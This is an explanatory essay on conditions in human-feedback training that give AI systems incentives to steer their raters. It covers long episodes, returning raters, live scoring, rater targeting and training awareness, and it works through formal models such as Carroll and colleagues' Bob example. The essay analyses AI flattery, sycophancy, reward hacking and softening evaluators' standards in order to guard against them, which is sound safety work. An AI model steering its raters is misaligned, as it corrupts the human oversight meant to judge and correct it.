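# Training conditions that make AI systems more or less likely to steer their human evaluators

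## How human judgments train a model, and six conditions that may invite steering

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Developers use these methods where nobody can write down a rule for good work, as with a helpful answer or sound moral reasoning. People called *raters*, or evaluators, judge samples of the system's behaviour, and training then makes the behaviour they rate highly more common. The system can raise its score by doing better work, but it can also do so by steering its raters. *Steering* means raising one's score by changing a rater's beliefs, feelings or standards in ways that do not reflect the quality of the work, for example by flattering raters or gradually weakening their idea of a good answer.

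### From ratings to rewards

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe a procedure with three steps: asking people many questions about what they want, training a model of their answers, and optimizing the AI system to do well according to that model. For a chatbot, the first step might have a rater read two replies to the same request and mark the better one. The second step produces a *reward model*, a neural network that takes in a request and a reply and outputs a number. Developers fit those numbers to the raters' choices. Because people are slower and more expensive than computers, the reward model can then score replies that no person will read. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot repeatedly writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make replies like the high-scoring ones more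 probable.

Developers may freeze the reward model or update it with new ratings as the chatbot changes. They may also skip the reward model and have a person who has just talked with the chatbot give the score directly. This score is called a *live rating*.

In the usual notation, training looks for the policy $\pi$ (the system's rule for choosing what to do) that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

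Here $R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ and ending up in situation $s_{t+1}$. The sum runs over $H$ steps, where $H$ is the *horizon*. The formula uses the same $R$ at every step, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that people change their minds, partly because of what an AI system has told them. If something the system does at step 3 makes a person more generous at step 10, the system gets extra reward at step 10 without doing better work.

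### A panel that deliberates with the model it scores

This could matter a great deal in a training set-up where five people meet with an AI over several sessions to discuss whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. The AI lays out arguments, answers objections and suggests cases to think about. After the last session, the panel deliberates and judges how good the AI's reasoning was, and that judgment becomes the reward.

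The panel is hypothetical, but people have proposed very similar training targets because better ones are scarce. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question "conceptual" when there is no realistic way to look up the answer and no widely accepted method for settling it, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Most of philosophy fits this description. A rater's snap judgment is a poor guide to such questions, so a natural alternative is to train on a slower one. Irving and Askell describe the ideal judgment as the answer a person would give after someone had pointed out their biases, with access to all the world's knowledge and as much time to think as they wanted. Philosophers call this "reflective equilibrium".

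In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Paul Christiano makes a more concrete proposal involving an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Most of the time, Hugh does not rate anything and Arthur predicts what he would say. But Christiano also suggests that Arthur could advise Hugh in real time to make him a better overseer. Arthur would then be helping to form the judgment that its own behaviour has to satisfy, as the AI does in front of the panel.

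In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposes that human philosophers grade AI systems, developers modify the systems to do better, and the improved systems grade the next generation. The graders would assess the quality of the reasoning, regardless of whether they agree with its conclusion.

That last instruction is more workable than it may sound. Cooper and colleagues' dataset includes an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, since the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique was that the "ought" is in the second premise, because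 calling all of Dahlia's beliefs true endorses her moral ones. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. They could agree on both critiques without first settling the nature of morality. Raters agreed less closely elsewhere. Four raters judging how strongly one critique damages a case for approval voting gave marks from 0.55 to 0.94.

When these raters differ widely, they discuss the item, and a rater who had overlooked a point may add a revised rating, with the original kept on file. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger version of the dataset, which has 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts. For roughly 50 of the arguments, between four and six people each gave independent ratings and then spent seven to eight hours in total discussing them. This is about as near to the panel as existing practice comes, but the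 raters talk to each other and no model in training takes part, which is a large difference. In the panel case, the AI supplies many of the overlooked points. Five panellists who agree after the same sessions with the same AI may agree because its reasoning was good or because it moved all five in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes fine-tuning a language model to predict expert ratings like these, as a step towards reward models for philosophical argument. The project's members expect *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of reasoning better) to be a major challenge once anyone optimizes a model against such a judge.

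In programming or mathematics, a developer can catch some of this by running the code or checking the proof. Long-range forecasts take longer to check, but the developer can grade the same forecaster on shorter-range questions. Joe Carlsmith observes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that philosophy, and ethics especially, never gets this kind of empirical feedback. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which trains AI models, but wrote the piece in a personal capacity; the example of the pigs is also Carlsmith's.) So the panel has no known answers to check its verdict against, and nothing in the verdict itself shows that it was steered. Asking the panellists whether they mean it does not help, because a person whose standards have shifted reports the new standards sincerely.

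### Steering and honest persuasion

Deliberation is supposed to change the minds of the five panel members, and an AI that raises a decisive consideration should change them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, want to remove a system's incentive to change people's preferences without giving it an incentive to keep them as they are. An incentive to preserve preferences would lead the system to resist natural changes, such as those caused by good arguments or evidence.

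In easy cases, a rough test for steering is whether the same move would have raised the score just as much if the reasoning had been bad. Flattery would have, and so would dragging out the last session until everyone wants to go home. Pointing to a hidden premise mostly would not, because it works only if the premise is there.

The test is hard to apply in less obvious cases. Carlsmith notes that direct brainwashing is plainly manipulative, while emotional rhetoric is much harder to classify. A description of how pigs behave in a laboratory may give a panellist evidence they lacked, but it may also stir feelings that have little to do with the argument. Framing is a worse problem, because an AI may be able to predict that a person will answer A to one accurate wording of a question and B to another. It has to choose some wording, and asking the person which one is fair does not help, since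 that question needs a wording too. Carlsmith expects highly capable AI systems to predict and control people's responses far better than parents can with their children or advertisers with their customers, so such dilemmas would come up constantly.

Asking the people affected may not settle whether influence is acceptable, because their judgments can change as a result of it. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well. The assistant, trained to maximize her future satisfaction, soothes her worries about her health and goes along with her unhealthy habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but her earlier self might have found the outcome horrifying. They also observe that changing the story in one of their examples, while keeping the mathematics the same, can make the influence seem desirable. They take this to suggest that formal structure alone may sometimes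 be insufficient to determine which influence is acceptable.

People can change their views when given time to think, even with no AI involved. Christiano concedes that a very long process of reflection might alter Hugh's priorities, perhaps making him care less about the real world, so he prefers to define approval by what Hugh would say after a few hours at a desk. If a panel changes its view over several sessions, that alone does not prove that anyone steered it.

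The AI need not intend any of this. Irving and Askell remark that a system that learns from human judgments might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. If replies that make the panel more lenient earn more reward, training makes those replies more frequent, whether or not anything in the model represents a plan to influence the panel.

### What counts as an episode

Whether training invites steering depends in large part on how long after an action its consequences can still affect training. This period is usually called an "episode", but the word has two meanings, which Carlsmith separates in the report *Scheming AIs*. The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or one conversation with a user, that developers have decided to call an episode and reward at the end of. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time after an action over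 which training actively punishes the model for failing to optimize. Consequences beyond that span have no causal effect on how training changes the model's behaviour.

In Carlsmith's simplest example, a training run starts on 1 January and ends on 1 July. The incentivized episode cannot be longer than six months, because nothing after 1 July affected how the model was adjusted. It may be much shorter. A model can still learn longer-term goals in training. For example, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes might acquire the goal of collecting gold coins forever, even though training did not directly push it to care about anything after those ten minutes.

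Suppose the panel's developers call each session an episode. That label is accurate if they score each session separately and credit the score only to what the AI did in that session. But if the final verdict affects how training treats the AI's remarks in the first session, the incentivized episode is the whole deliberation. From here on, "episode" means the stretch of behaviour over which training credits earlier actions with later reward.

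Working out the length of the incentivized episode takes some care. Carlsmith describes an agent that each day can take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. If the incentivized episode is one day, training should not push the agent towards generosity. Whether it does depends on the learning algorithm, and Krueger and colleagues tested several on a problem of this sort. Developers can also lengthen the episode without noticing by adding an *outer loop*, a second selection process that compares whole models over a longer period than the ordinary training step covers. In Carlsmith's toy example, 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each, learning as they go, and the developers keep whichever does best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed early games to do well in the last one would have an advantage, even if the ordinary training step treated each game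 separately. This pressure may be weak compared with that of the ordinary training. For the panel, the outer loop might simply be a company comparing several versions of its model after a month of sessions and keeping the one with the best verdicts.

### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

A long episode does not guarantee steering, and three terms from Krueger and colleagues help explain why. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would increase performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training experience. It is *pursued* if the learner performs the behaviour.

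Their example is a system that recommends articles and earns reward for predicting what users will click. If some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, the system has an incentive to drive away the less predictable ones. An algorithm that gets no information about how its recommendations change the user base will not learn to act on that incentive, so the incentive stays hidden. Adding an outer training loop that gets that information can reveal it. Even then, the system may not act on the incentive, either because working out which articles repel which users is too hard or because improving its predictions earns more reward.

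The incentive to steer the panel is present if softening the panellists would raise the verdict. It is revealed if training can connect the softening with the verdict, and a model that steers is pursuing it. The distinction matters when interpreting experiments, because a model that does not steer may lack the incentive or may have failed to find it. Krueger and colleagues warn that limited capacity, too little training or chance can each cause that failure.

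### The six conditions

Each of the following conditions would act mainly on one of these stages, though some reach into a second.

1. *Episodes that span the deliberation.* If training credits the AI's early remarks with the panel's final verdict, it can reinforce remarks that prepare the panel to be generous later. This would turn an incentive that is already present into a revealed one.

2. *Evaluators who return.* Time spent on winning over a panellist pays off in later ratings only if that panellist comes back to give some, so returning raters would make a further incentive present. Training reveals it only if the episode, or an outer loop, reaches from one visit to the next. Krueger and colleagues propose the reverse as a remedy: rotate learners between environments, so that none stays long enough to profit from what it has "invested" in one.

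3. *Live humans in place of a frozen reward model.* A conversation can change a person, while a frozen reward model keeps the same standards however long training runs. Live rating would therefore make the incentive to change the scorer present. Freezing leaves another problem in place, since a reward model fitted to the ratings of people who liked flattery will go on rewarding flattery.

4. *Knowledge of who is rating.* A model that can tell raters apart can engage in *targeting*, which means steering only the people on whom it works and behaving well with the rest. This would make an incentive for selective steering present that a model blind to the differences could not act on. Without such knowledge the worry is a *threshold shift*, where the model becomes readier to please everyone because it cannot tell which raters reward it.

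5. *The strength of optimization*, or how far training pushes a model from its starting behaviour towards high reward. Light training may never come across a steering strategy that harder training would find, so strength would bear on whether a model pursues an incentive already revealed to it. Irving and Askell raise the worry for AI systems that debate each other before a human judge: against a weak judge, the best possible debater might win with convincing but wrong arguments.

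6. *Awareness of training.* Situational awareness is a model's knowledge that it is in training or under test, and of how it is scored. Christiano notes that a clever enough learner will eventually work out that "approval" refers to whatever the overseer later enters into the system. Such a model could aim at the entry itself without first stumbling on steering by trial and error, so awareness would act on pursuit. It might also carry the behaviour past the end of the episode, to later verdicts that training never credited to the model's earlier actions.

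## Formal models of raters whose judgment can change

The usual training formula contains one reward function, $R$, and so has no place for a rater who changes. Carroll and colleagues make a place by extending the *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of situations $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a rule $\mathcal{T}$ for the probability of each next situation, and a reward function. Their *dynamic-reward* version adds a set $\Theta$ of states of mind:

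$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

Each state of mind $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which gives the ratings a person in that state would assign. The transition function becomes $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, so a single action can change both the world and the person.

A rater's state of mind here includes anything that affects their ratings, so moods and beliefs count as well as values. Methods that learn a reward function from ratings cannot reliably separate these influences, so a reward model trained on the panel's ratings would reflect the panellists' gratitude or tiredness along with their considered views.

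If the same person can give the same action different marks at different times, whoever builds the model has to decide which marks count. They could use the person's judgment at the start, at each step or at the end. Each choice is a different scoring rule, and these rules can reward opposite behaviour.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

People also change without any AI, so a definition of influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use a policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ that always does nothing. Let $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ be the sequence of states of mind a person goes through. A policy $\pi$ *influences* the person if it changes the probabilities of those sequences:

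$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

A scoring rule creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that maximizes the score makes the person develop differently than they otherwise would have.

For the panel, doing nothing presumably means that the five people deliberate without the AI. If so, an AI that points out a decisive flaw in an argument counts as influencing them, and so does one that flatters them. The definition also covers side effects, where the top-scoring policy changes the person but the change adds nothing to the score. Influence incentives therefore include more than incentives to steer.

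Separating good changes from bad ones requires knowing what caused them, which the definition leaves out. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes "legitimate" changes in moral judgment over time, which an AI should ideally follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which developers might want it to ignore. A change that happens because someone has thought through all the information is a good candidate for the first kind.

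### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example in Carroll and colleagues has one person, Bob, and two states of mind. Natural Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step the AI can show him some, which turns him into influenced Bob, or do nothing, which returns him to natural Bob. These are the marks each Bob gives:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
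| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

(The marks for doing nothing come from an example about a personal trainer that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.)

Bob starts out natural. Three scoring rules give three different sums over an episode of $H$ steps:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t)}_{\text{live, at each step}} \qquad \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(a_t)}_{\text{one final verdict}} \qquad \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(a_t)}_{\text{initial standards, frozen}}$$

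Under live scoring, Bob scores each action according to his state of mind when the AI takes it. Under a final verdict, he scores the whole episode according to his state of mind after the last action. Under frozen scoring, he scores everything according to his state of mind at the start, even if it has since changed. The totals for always doing nothing and for always influencing him are as follows.

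| Scoring rule | Policy | $H=1$ | $H=2$ | $H=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live, at each step | Do nothing | **10** | **20** | 30 |
| | Influence | −100 | 0 | **100** |
| One final verdict | Do nothing | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| | Influence | **100** | **200** | **300** |
| Initial standards, frozen | Do nothing | **10** | **20** | **30** |
| | Influence | −100 | −200 | −300 |

Policies that mix the two actions never beat the better of these two totals, so the bold entries are the maxima.

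With live scoring, influencing Bob scores −100 on the first step, because natural Bob marks it, and 100 on each later step. Over two steps the total is 0, which is worse than the 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps it is 100, which is better than 30. Over $H$ steps, influencing him scores $100H - 200$ and leaving him alone scores $10H$, so influence scores higher whenever there are at least three steps.

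When Bob's final judgment determines the reward, the AI has no early loss to make up for. It shows Bob one conspiracy theory, his judgment changes, and he then awards 100 for something he would have scored −100 before. Carroll and colleagues call this rule "carte blanche for influence incentives", and here the AI has an incentive to influence Bob even in a single-step episode.

A defender of live scoring could accept the result at $H=3$ and argue that, if the numbers are right, Bob is better off in total as a conspiracy theorist. That defence requires adding scores from two different Bobs as though they used the same scale, and philosophers dispute whether this is legitimate. Natural Bob also can't protect himself by raising his penalty to match the horizon. If he is allowed to do that, influenced Bob is allowed to raise his reward in reply, and the two can keep raising their numbers indefinitely.

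### What the final verdict means for the panel

The panel deliberates with the AI and then judges the AI's reasoning, so its members are in the same position as Bob after the last action. Bob's case shows that their verdict can reward the AI for making them more lenient even in a short episode. Developers could split the deliberation into single sessions and score each separately, but if the panellists score a session after it has affected them, the verdict is still a final one with $H=1$.

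The condition for trouble is easy to write down. Suppose a session can either leave the panellists' standards alone or soften them. Softening wins if

$$R_{\text{soft}}(\text{softening session}) > R_{\text{fresh}}(\text{honest session})$$

that is, if softened panellists like the session that softened them more than panellists with intact standards like an honest one. What the latter would have thought of the softening session does not enter into it.

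The same problem can affect live ratings. The formula for live scoring takes Bob's mark for step $t$ before that step has changed him, but someone who clicks a thumbs-up has already read the reply. Carroll and colleagues allow that ordinary training on ratings of single replies might reflect the person either before or after the reply. If it reflects the person after, the total for influencing Bob over one step goes from −100 to 100, and live scoring no longer has the protection it had at short horizons. They suggest that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear, can be understood this way, with each reply influencing the rater as they read it.

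Bob's tastes reverse completely, which may seem unlikely for a panel of five people discussing pigs. Another example from the paper is closer to a panel that only becomes more generous. A fresh rater gives 5 if the AI does nothing and 0 if it influences them. An influenced rater gives 25 and 20 for the same two actions. Both prefer that the AI do nothing, by 5 points. But under live scoring over two steps, influencing the rater and then doing nothing earns $0 + 25 = 25$, against $5 + 5 = 10$ for doing nothing both times. Under a final verdict, influencing the rater earns 20 after one step, against 5 for doing nothing.

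The incentive here comes entirely from the general rise in scores, which suggests a partial remedy. If the influenced rater compared the two actions side by side instead of scoring each one, the extra 20 points would cancel and the rater would prefer doing nothing. Comparisons would not help with Bob, whose ranking has reversed.

### Why long horizons favour influence

In Bob's example, influence became worthwhile at the third step because of the particular numbers used. Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues gives a general condition under which live scoring must eventually reward influence.

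The theorem assumes a finite process with exactly two states of mind, $\theta_{\text{nat}}$ and $\theta_{\text{inf}}$. The person starts in $\theta_{\text{nat}}$, in situation $s_0$. Every action has a certain outcome, with no chance involved. Only one action, available in some situation the AI can reach, moves the person to $\theta_{\text{inf}}$, and from there the person never returns. Let $s'$ be the situation just after that action, and let $\Pi_{\text{nat}}$ be the set of policies that never take it. The long-run average reward of a policy under live scoring is

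$$\bar{r}(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h} \sum_{t=0}^{h-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

starting from situation $s$ and state of mind $\theta$. If there is a policy $\pi$ such that, for some $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\bar{r}(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{inf}}) \;-\; \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{\text{nat}}} \bar{r}(\pi', s_0, \theta_{\text{nat}}) \;>\; \varepsilon$$

then live scoring creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently large horizon $H$.

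If the AI can get more reward per step from the changed person than it could ever get per step from the unchanged one, then every optimal policy changes the person, given enough steps. The proof is that changing the person takes a fixed number of steps, so the AI gives up only a fixed amount of reward to do it. After that, its advantage grows on average by more than some minimum amount per step, and eventually exceeds the reward it gave up.

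Bob does not strictly satisfy the assumptions, because doing nothing returns him to his earlier state. But the arithmetic is the same, since a gain of 90 per step takes three steps to make up a fixed shortfall of 200.

The theorem also explains why returning raters might matter. A panellist who comes back every month gives the AI many more scores in which to regain the reward it gave up to win them over, provided that training credits early behaviour with those later scores. But two of the theorem's premises could fail for real panellists. Leniency may wear off between visits, whereas $\theta_{\text{inf}}$ is permanent. And where marks have a ceiling, an AI that already earns nearly full marks through good reasoning gains little from a softer rater, so it takes much longer to regain that reward, if it ever does.

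### Why a longer horizon sometimes helps

Carroll and colleagues argue against any simple rule for setting the horizon, such as keeping it as short as possible, which Theorem 1 might suggest, because its length affects influence in three ways.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If persuading someone takes ten steps, a system trained on five-step episodes cannot do it. A longer horizon also makes influence more worthwhile, since there is more time to make up for any initial loss, as there was with Bob. But it can also make influence less worthwhile, by including later drawbacks that a shorter horizon would leave out.

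One of their constructed examples passes through all three. The AI must commit at the start to either influencing a person at every step or doing nothing. Doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step. Influence earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one per step, much as a rater might slowly tire of flattery. With a horizon of 1, the AI cannot change the person. From 2 to 5 steps it can, but it earns less than it would by doing nothing. From 6 to 15 steps influence earns more; at 15 steps, it earns 19 against 15. At 16 steps influence earns 15 against 16, and doing nothing remains better at all longer horizons. Lengthening the episode from 5 steps to 10 would therefore create an influence incentive, and lengthening it again to 20 would remove it.

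In a more familiar example, a recommender system can show a user news or clickbait. A trusting user engages more with clickbait at first, but then becomes disillusioned with the recommendations and engages less from then on. A system with a horizon of one step shows clickbait to every trusting user, while one that looks two steps ahead and replans after each step shows news. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube successfully tested longer horizons, partly to avoid clickbait. They also raise the hypothetical possibility that a longer horizon would let a recommender discover how to make people addicted, which a short-sighted one could not.

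When an episode has a definite end, the last step remains a weak point. With two steps of live scoring, the best policy shows news first and clickbait second, because at the second step there is no later engagement to lose. The last session with a panel that will never meet again has the same weakness.

The clickbait example also reverses the ranking of the other two scoring rules. Scoring by the user's final verdict leads the system to show news, because a disillusioned user looking back rates clickbait poorly. Scoring by the user's initial standards leads it to show clickbait forever, because a user who still trusted clickbait would have kept clicking. This is the best argument for asking a panel at the end of its deliberation. A late judgment can take account of bad reasoning that raters have learned to spot with time and experience, though it fails when the bad reasoning is what changed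 the raters.

### The dispute over short-sighted training

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about reward horizons. Carroll and colleagues cite Krueger and colleagues and an earlier paper by Carroll (2023) as arguing for *myopic* systems, which optimize only for immediate reward. For the opposing view, they cite Farquhar and colleagues (2022) and Everitt and colleagues (2021), who give examples of influence that increases reward within one step.

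The two positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of influence. Short horizons eliminate any strategy that needs more steps than training gives credit for, and they remove some others by leaving too little time for them to increase reward. They do nothing about flattery that works within a single reply. For the panel, scoring each session separately would help a lot if the steering that earns the most reward takes weeks of preparation, but very little if one well-placed remark is enough. The mathematics doesn't settle which is true, because that depends on how people respond.

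Short horizons also have a drawback, because a system that ignores the future may be worse at its job. For example, an AI that is supposed to build an argument over several sessions needs some reason to lay the groundwork. One proposed compromise trains the AI only on single steps and relies on an overseer to reward groundwork by approving steps they expect to help later.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. In 2016 YouTube chose each video according to how much watching it was predicted to lead to over the rest of the session. Each choice looked like a single step, but the system was predicting a long-term quantity. If a company repeatedly deploys such a system and retrains the predictor on how long people actually watch, each round improves the predictions for the current policy and then uses them to improve the policy. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the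 predictions are accurate enough, this process leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning with a long horizon. They concede that accurate predictions are hard to get and that real users and platforms keep changing.

The panel's developers could unintentionally create the same problem. To avoid rewarding early remarks with the final verdict, they might score each session separately, using a model that predicts the final verdict from what happened in that session. But each time they retrained that model on new verdicts, they would reintroduce the long horizon.

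### Freezing the rater's standards

Freezing Bob's initial standards was the only rule under which the system did not influence him at any horizon. A frozen reward model works in much the same way and removes the most direct reason to change anyone's standards.

Frozen standards still have two drawbacks. The first is *lock-in*. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers collect his ratings, the best policy under those ratings keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest, the AI's best move is to draw him back in, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues give a milder example, a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the training rewards the chatbot for encouraging them, even if he would later have come to question them.

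The second drawback is that an AI that serves a person's initial standards may have to turn them into somebody who rejects those standards. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. By his initial standards, the AI should push him into poetry and keep him there. Once he is a poet, he hates it and would rate every further step at −10, but his score by those initial standards stays high throughout. Carroll and colleagues point out that the example can be changed to make the later Derek arbitrarily unhappy.

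Derek's AI influences him but does not steer him, because its score depends on his earlier judgment and changing his mind does not raise it. The change is a side effect of getting him to write poems. Freezing therefore removes the incentive to steer but leaves other incentives that change people, including some harmful ones.

For the panel, it is hard to choose when to freeze the standards used in the reward model. The AI has not influenced the standards the panellists held before deliberating, but the deliberation was meant to improve them. Their standards afterwards may be better, but if they deliberated with an earlier version of the AI, the reward model will preserve any bias that version introduced, as well as any improvement.

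### Why retraining reopens the channel

Updating the reward model every few months would let it keep up with people who have changed their minds for good reasons, but it would also let the AI's influence on raters back into training. Some people change after talking with the current version. They then supply the next round of ratings, which developers use to fit a new reward model and train the next version. Carroll and colleagues observe that retraining may not even fix lock-in, because Bob the conspiracy theorist, asked again for his preferences, will say that he wants more conspiracy theories.

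*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies this kind of loop, in which retraining and users' preferences change together. It contrasts its approach with earlier theory on repeated alignment, which treats human preferences as coming from outside the process. The general theory of such loops is called *performative prediction*. In these loops, a deployed model changes the data it will later face, as when applicants alter their applications to suit an automated screening system. The loop can also involve a whole society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies the question that Carroll and colleagues asked about one user to a population whose values drift.

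Whether the loop creates an incentive to steer raters or only drift depends on whether a model is credited for its effect on later ratings. While the current version trains against the current reward model, it cannot raise its score by changing people, because their new ratings arrive after its training has ended. It may still change them, and the change carries over to the next version's training, but no training step has rewarded the change itself. If an outer loop chooses between models by their later ratings, however, a version that makes people easier to please has an advantage, so selection can favour steering even though every reward model stayed frozen while in use.

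Live rating shortens this loop to a single conversation, and it may also give an AI more ways to influence a rater. The forum post *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* compares two ways of training a cooking robot. In one, the robot cooks several dinners and a person ranks the results. In the other, the person and the robot cook together, and the robot can ask clarifying questions and remark that lasagne is healthier or more popular than pizza. The post predicts that the second arrangement would offer much more room for shifting what the person wants. This prediction rests on plausibility, not an experiment, but it is relevant to deliberation, which is an arrangement of the second kind.

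### Asking for everyone's agreement

Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules in all and find that each one either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. The most careful of them, which they propose themselves, requires that every state of mind the person could reach prefer the AI's policy to doing nothing:

$$V_\theta(\pi) \;\geq\; V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ in } \Theta$$

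Here $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the average total mark that a person in state of mind $\theta$ would give the whole episode if the AI followed policy $\pi$.

Among the policies that pass, the rule picks one that no other passing policy beats for some states of mind without being worse for others. This permits influence that a person would welcome in every state of mind. Taylor, who cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, would rather the AI nudged them towards either career than left them stuck, and would still think so after becoming a cook or a teacher. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

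Applied to the panel, the rule would let the AI change panellists' minds only in ways that both the original and the changed panellists prefer to the AI's absence. Many good moral arguments would fail this test, because people often dislike an argument's conclusion until they have accepted it. In response, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) recommends measuring and governing AI influence on how people form their preferences, instead of relying on the right fixed target to control it.

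### Riggable and influenceable learning

The scoring rules above assume that the person has some reward function at every moment. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) looks at the process from the AI's side. The agent does not know its reward function at first. It learns the function while acting, and it knows how its actions affect what it will learn.

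One example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. If the answer is "banker", the child's reward function becomes $R_B$, which is easy to satisfy and yields 10. If the answer is "doctor", it becomes $R_D$, which is harder and yields 1. The child can ask either the mother or the father, and the first answer fixes the reward function. Whether the child can influence its reward function by choosing whom to ask depends on what it expects each parent to say.

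Suppose the parents always agree, though the child does not know on what. Asking either of them then reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning *uninfluenceable*. Formally, there must be some fixed link $\eta$ from the true environment $\mu$ to the reward function, so that the history of events $h$ serves only as evidence about the environment:

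$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask, so the learning is *riggable*. It will ask the mother even if asking her costs 1 point whichever career is right, because it then gets $10 - 1 = 9$ instead of the 1 it would get after asking the father. An outsider would find this absurd, since asking the mother is worse whether the goal is to become a banker or a doctor.

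Between these lies the case where each parent's answer is like an independent coin toss. The child cannot favour banking, because either parent is equally likely to recommend it. Learning is *unriggable* when, as here, the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function it expects to end up with:

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid h] \quad \text{is the same for every policy } \pi$$

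(The full definition requires this from every point in the history onwards.) But the learning is still influenceable. If the mother would have said "banker" and the father "doctor", the choice of which parent to ask decides the career, and no prior fact about the world makes either answer right. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An unriggable process can be influenceable, as this one is, but for any unriggable process Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same optimal behaviour, if they can enlarge the set of possible environments.

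For the panel, the learning is riggable if the AI can predict, before the sessions begin, that one way of presenting the case will on average leave the panel with more lenient standards than another. This seems almost unavoidable with people. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that any process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, and deliberation is meant to let the panel modify its standards. The definition of riggability, like that of influence, does not separate steering from teaching, because an AI that can improve the panel's standards by explaining something also has a choice about where those standards end up.

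Their remedy is to make the reward depend on something the AI cannot influence. If the instruction is "Maximize the reward that someone will write in this envelope in an hour", the AI has a reason to write the reward itself. Changing the instruction to "Maximize the reward that someone would have written in this envelope in an hour if we had never switched you on" removes that reason, because whatever the AI writes is no evidence about what would have happened in its absence. For the panel, the equivalent would be the verdict that the five people would have reached without the AI. One of the eight scoring rules in Carroll and colleagues has the same basis, and they note the drawback that the AI gets no reward for helping people reach better standards than they would have reached without it.

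There is also the practical obstacle that whoever judges the AI's reasoning has to read it. *An investigation into when agents may be incentivized to manipulate our beliefs*, another forum post, doubts that anyone can completely cut the causal link from an AI's output to people's beliefs and still get useful feedback from them. Having a separate panel that never spoke to the AI read the transcripts would rule out steering that depends on a personal relationship, but the AI could still steer the panel through the text.

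### From optimal policies to trained ones

Nearly all of these results concern optimal policies, which training may never find. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the results show that an incentive is present. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the person's reward functions, and how they change, are already known. They offer their examples as proof that each scoring rule can fail, but don't estimate how often.

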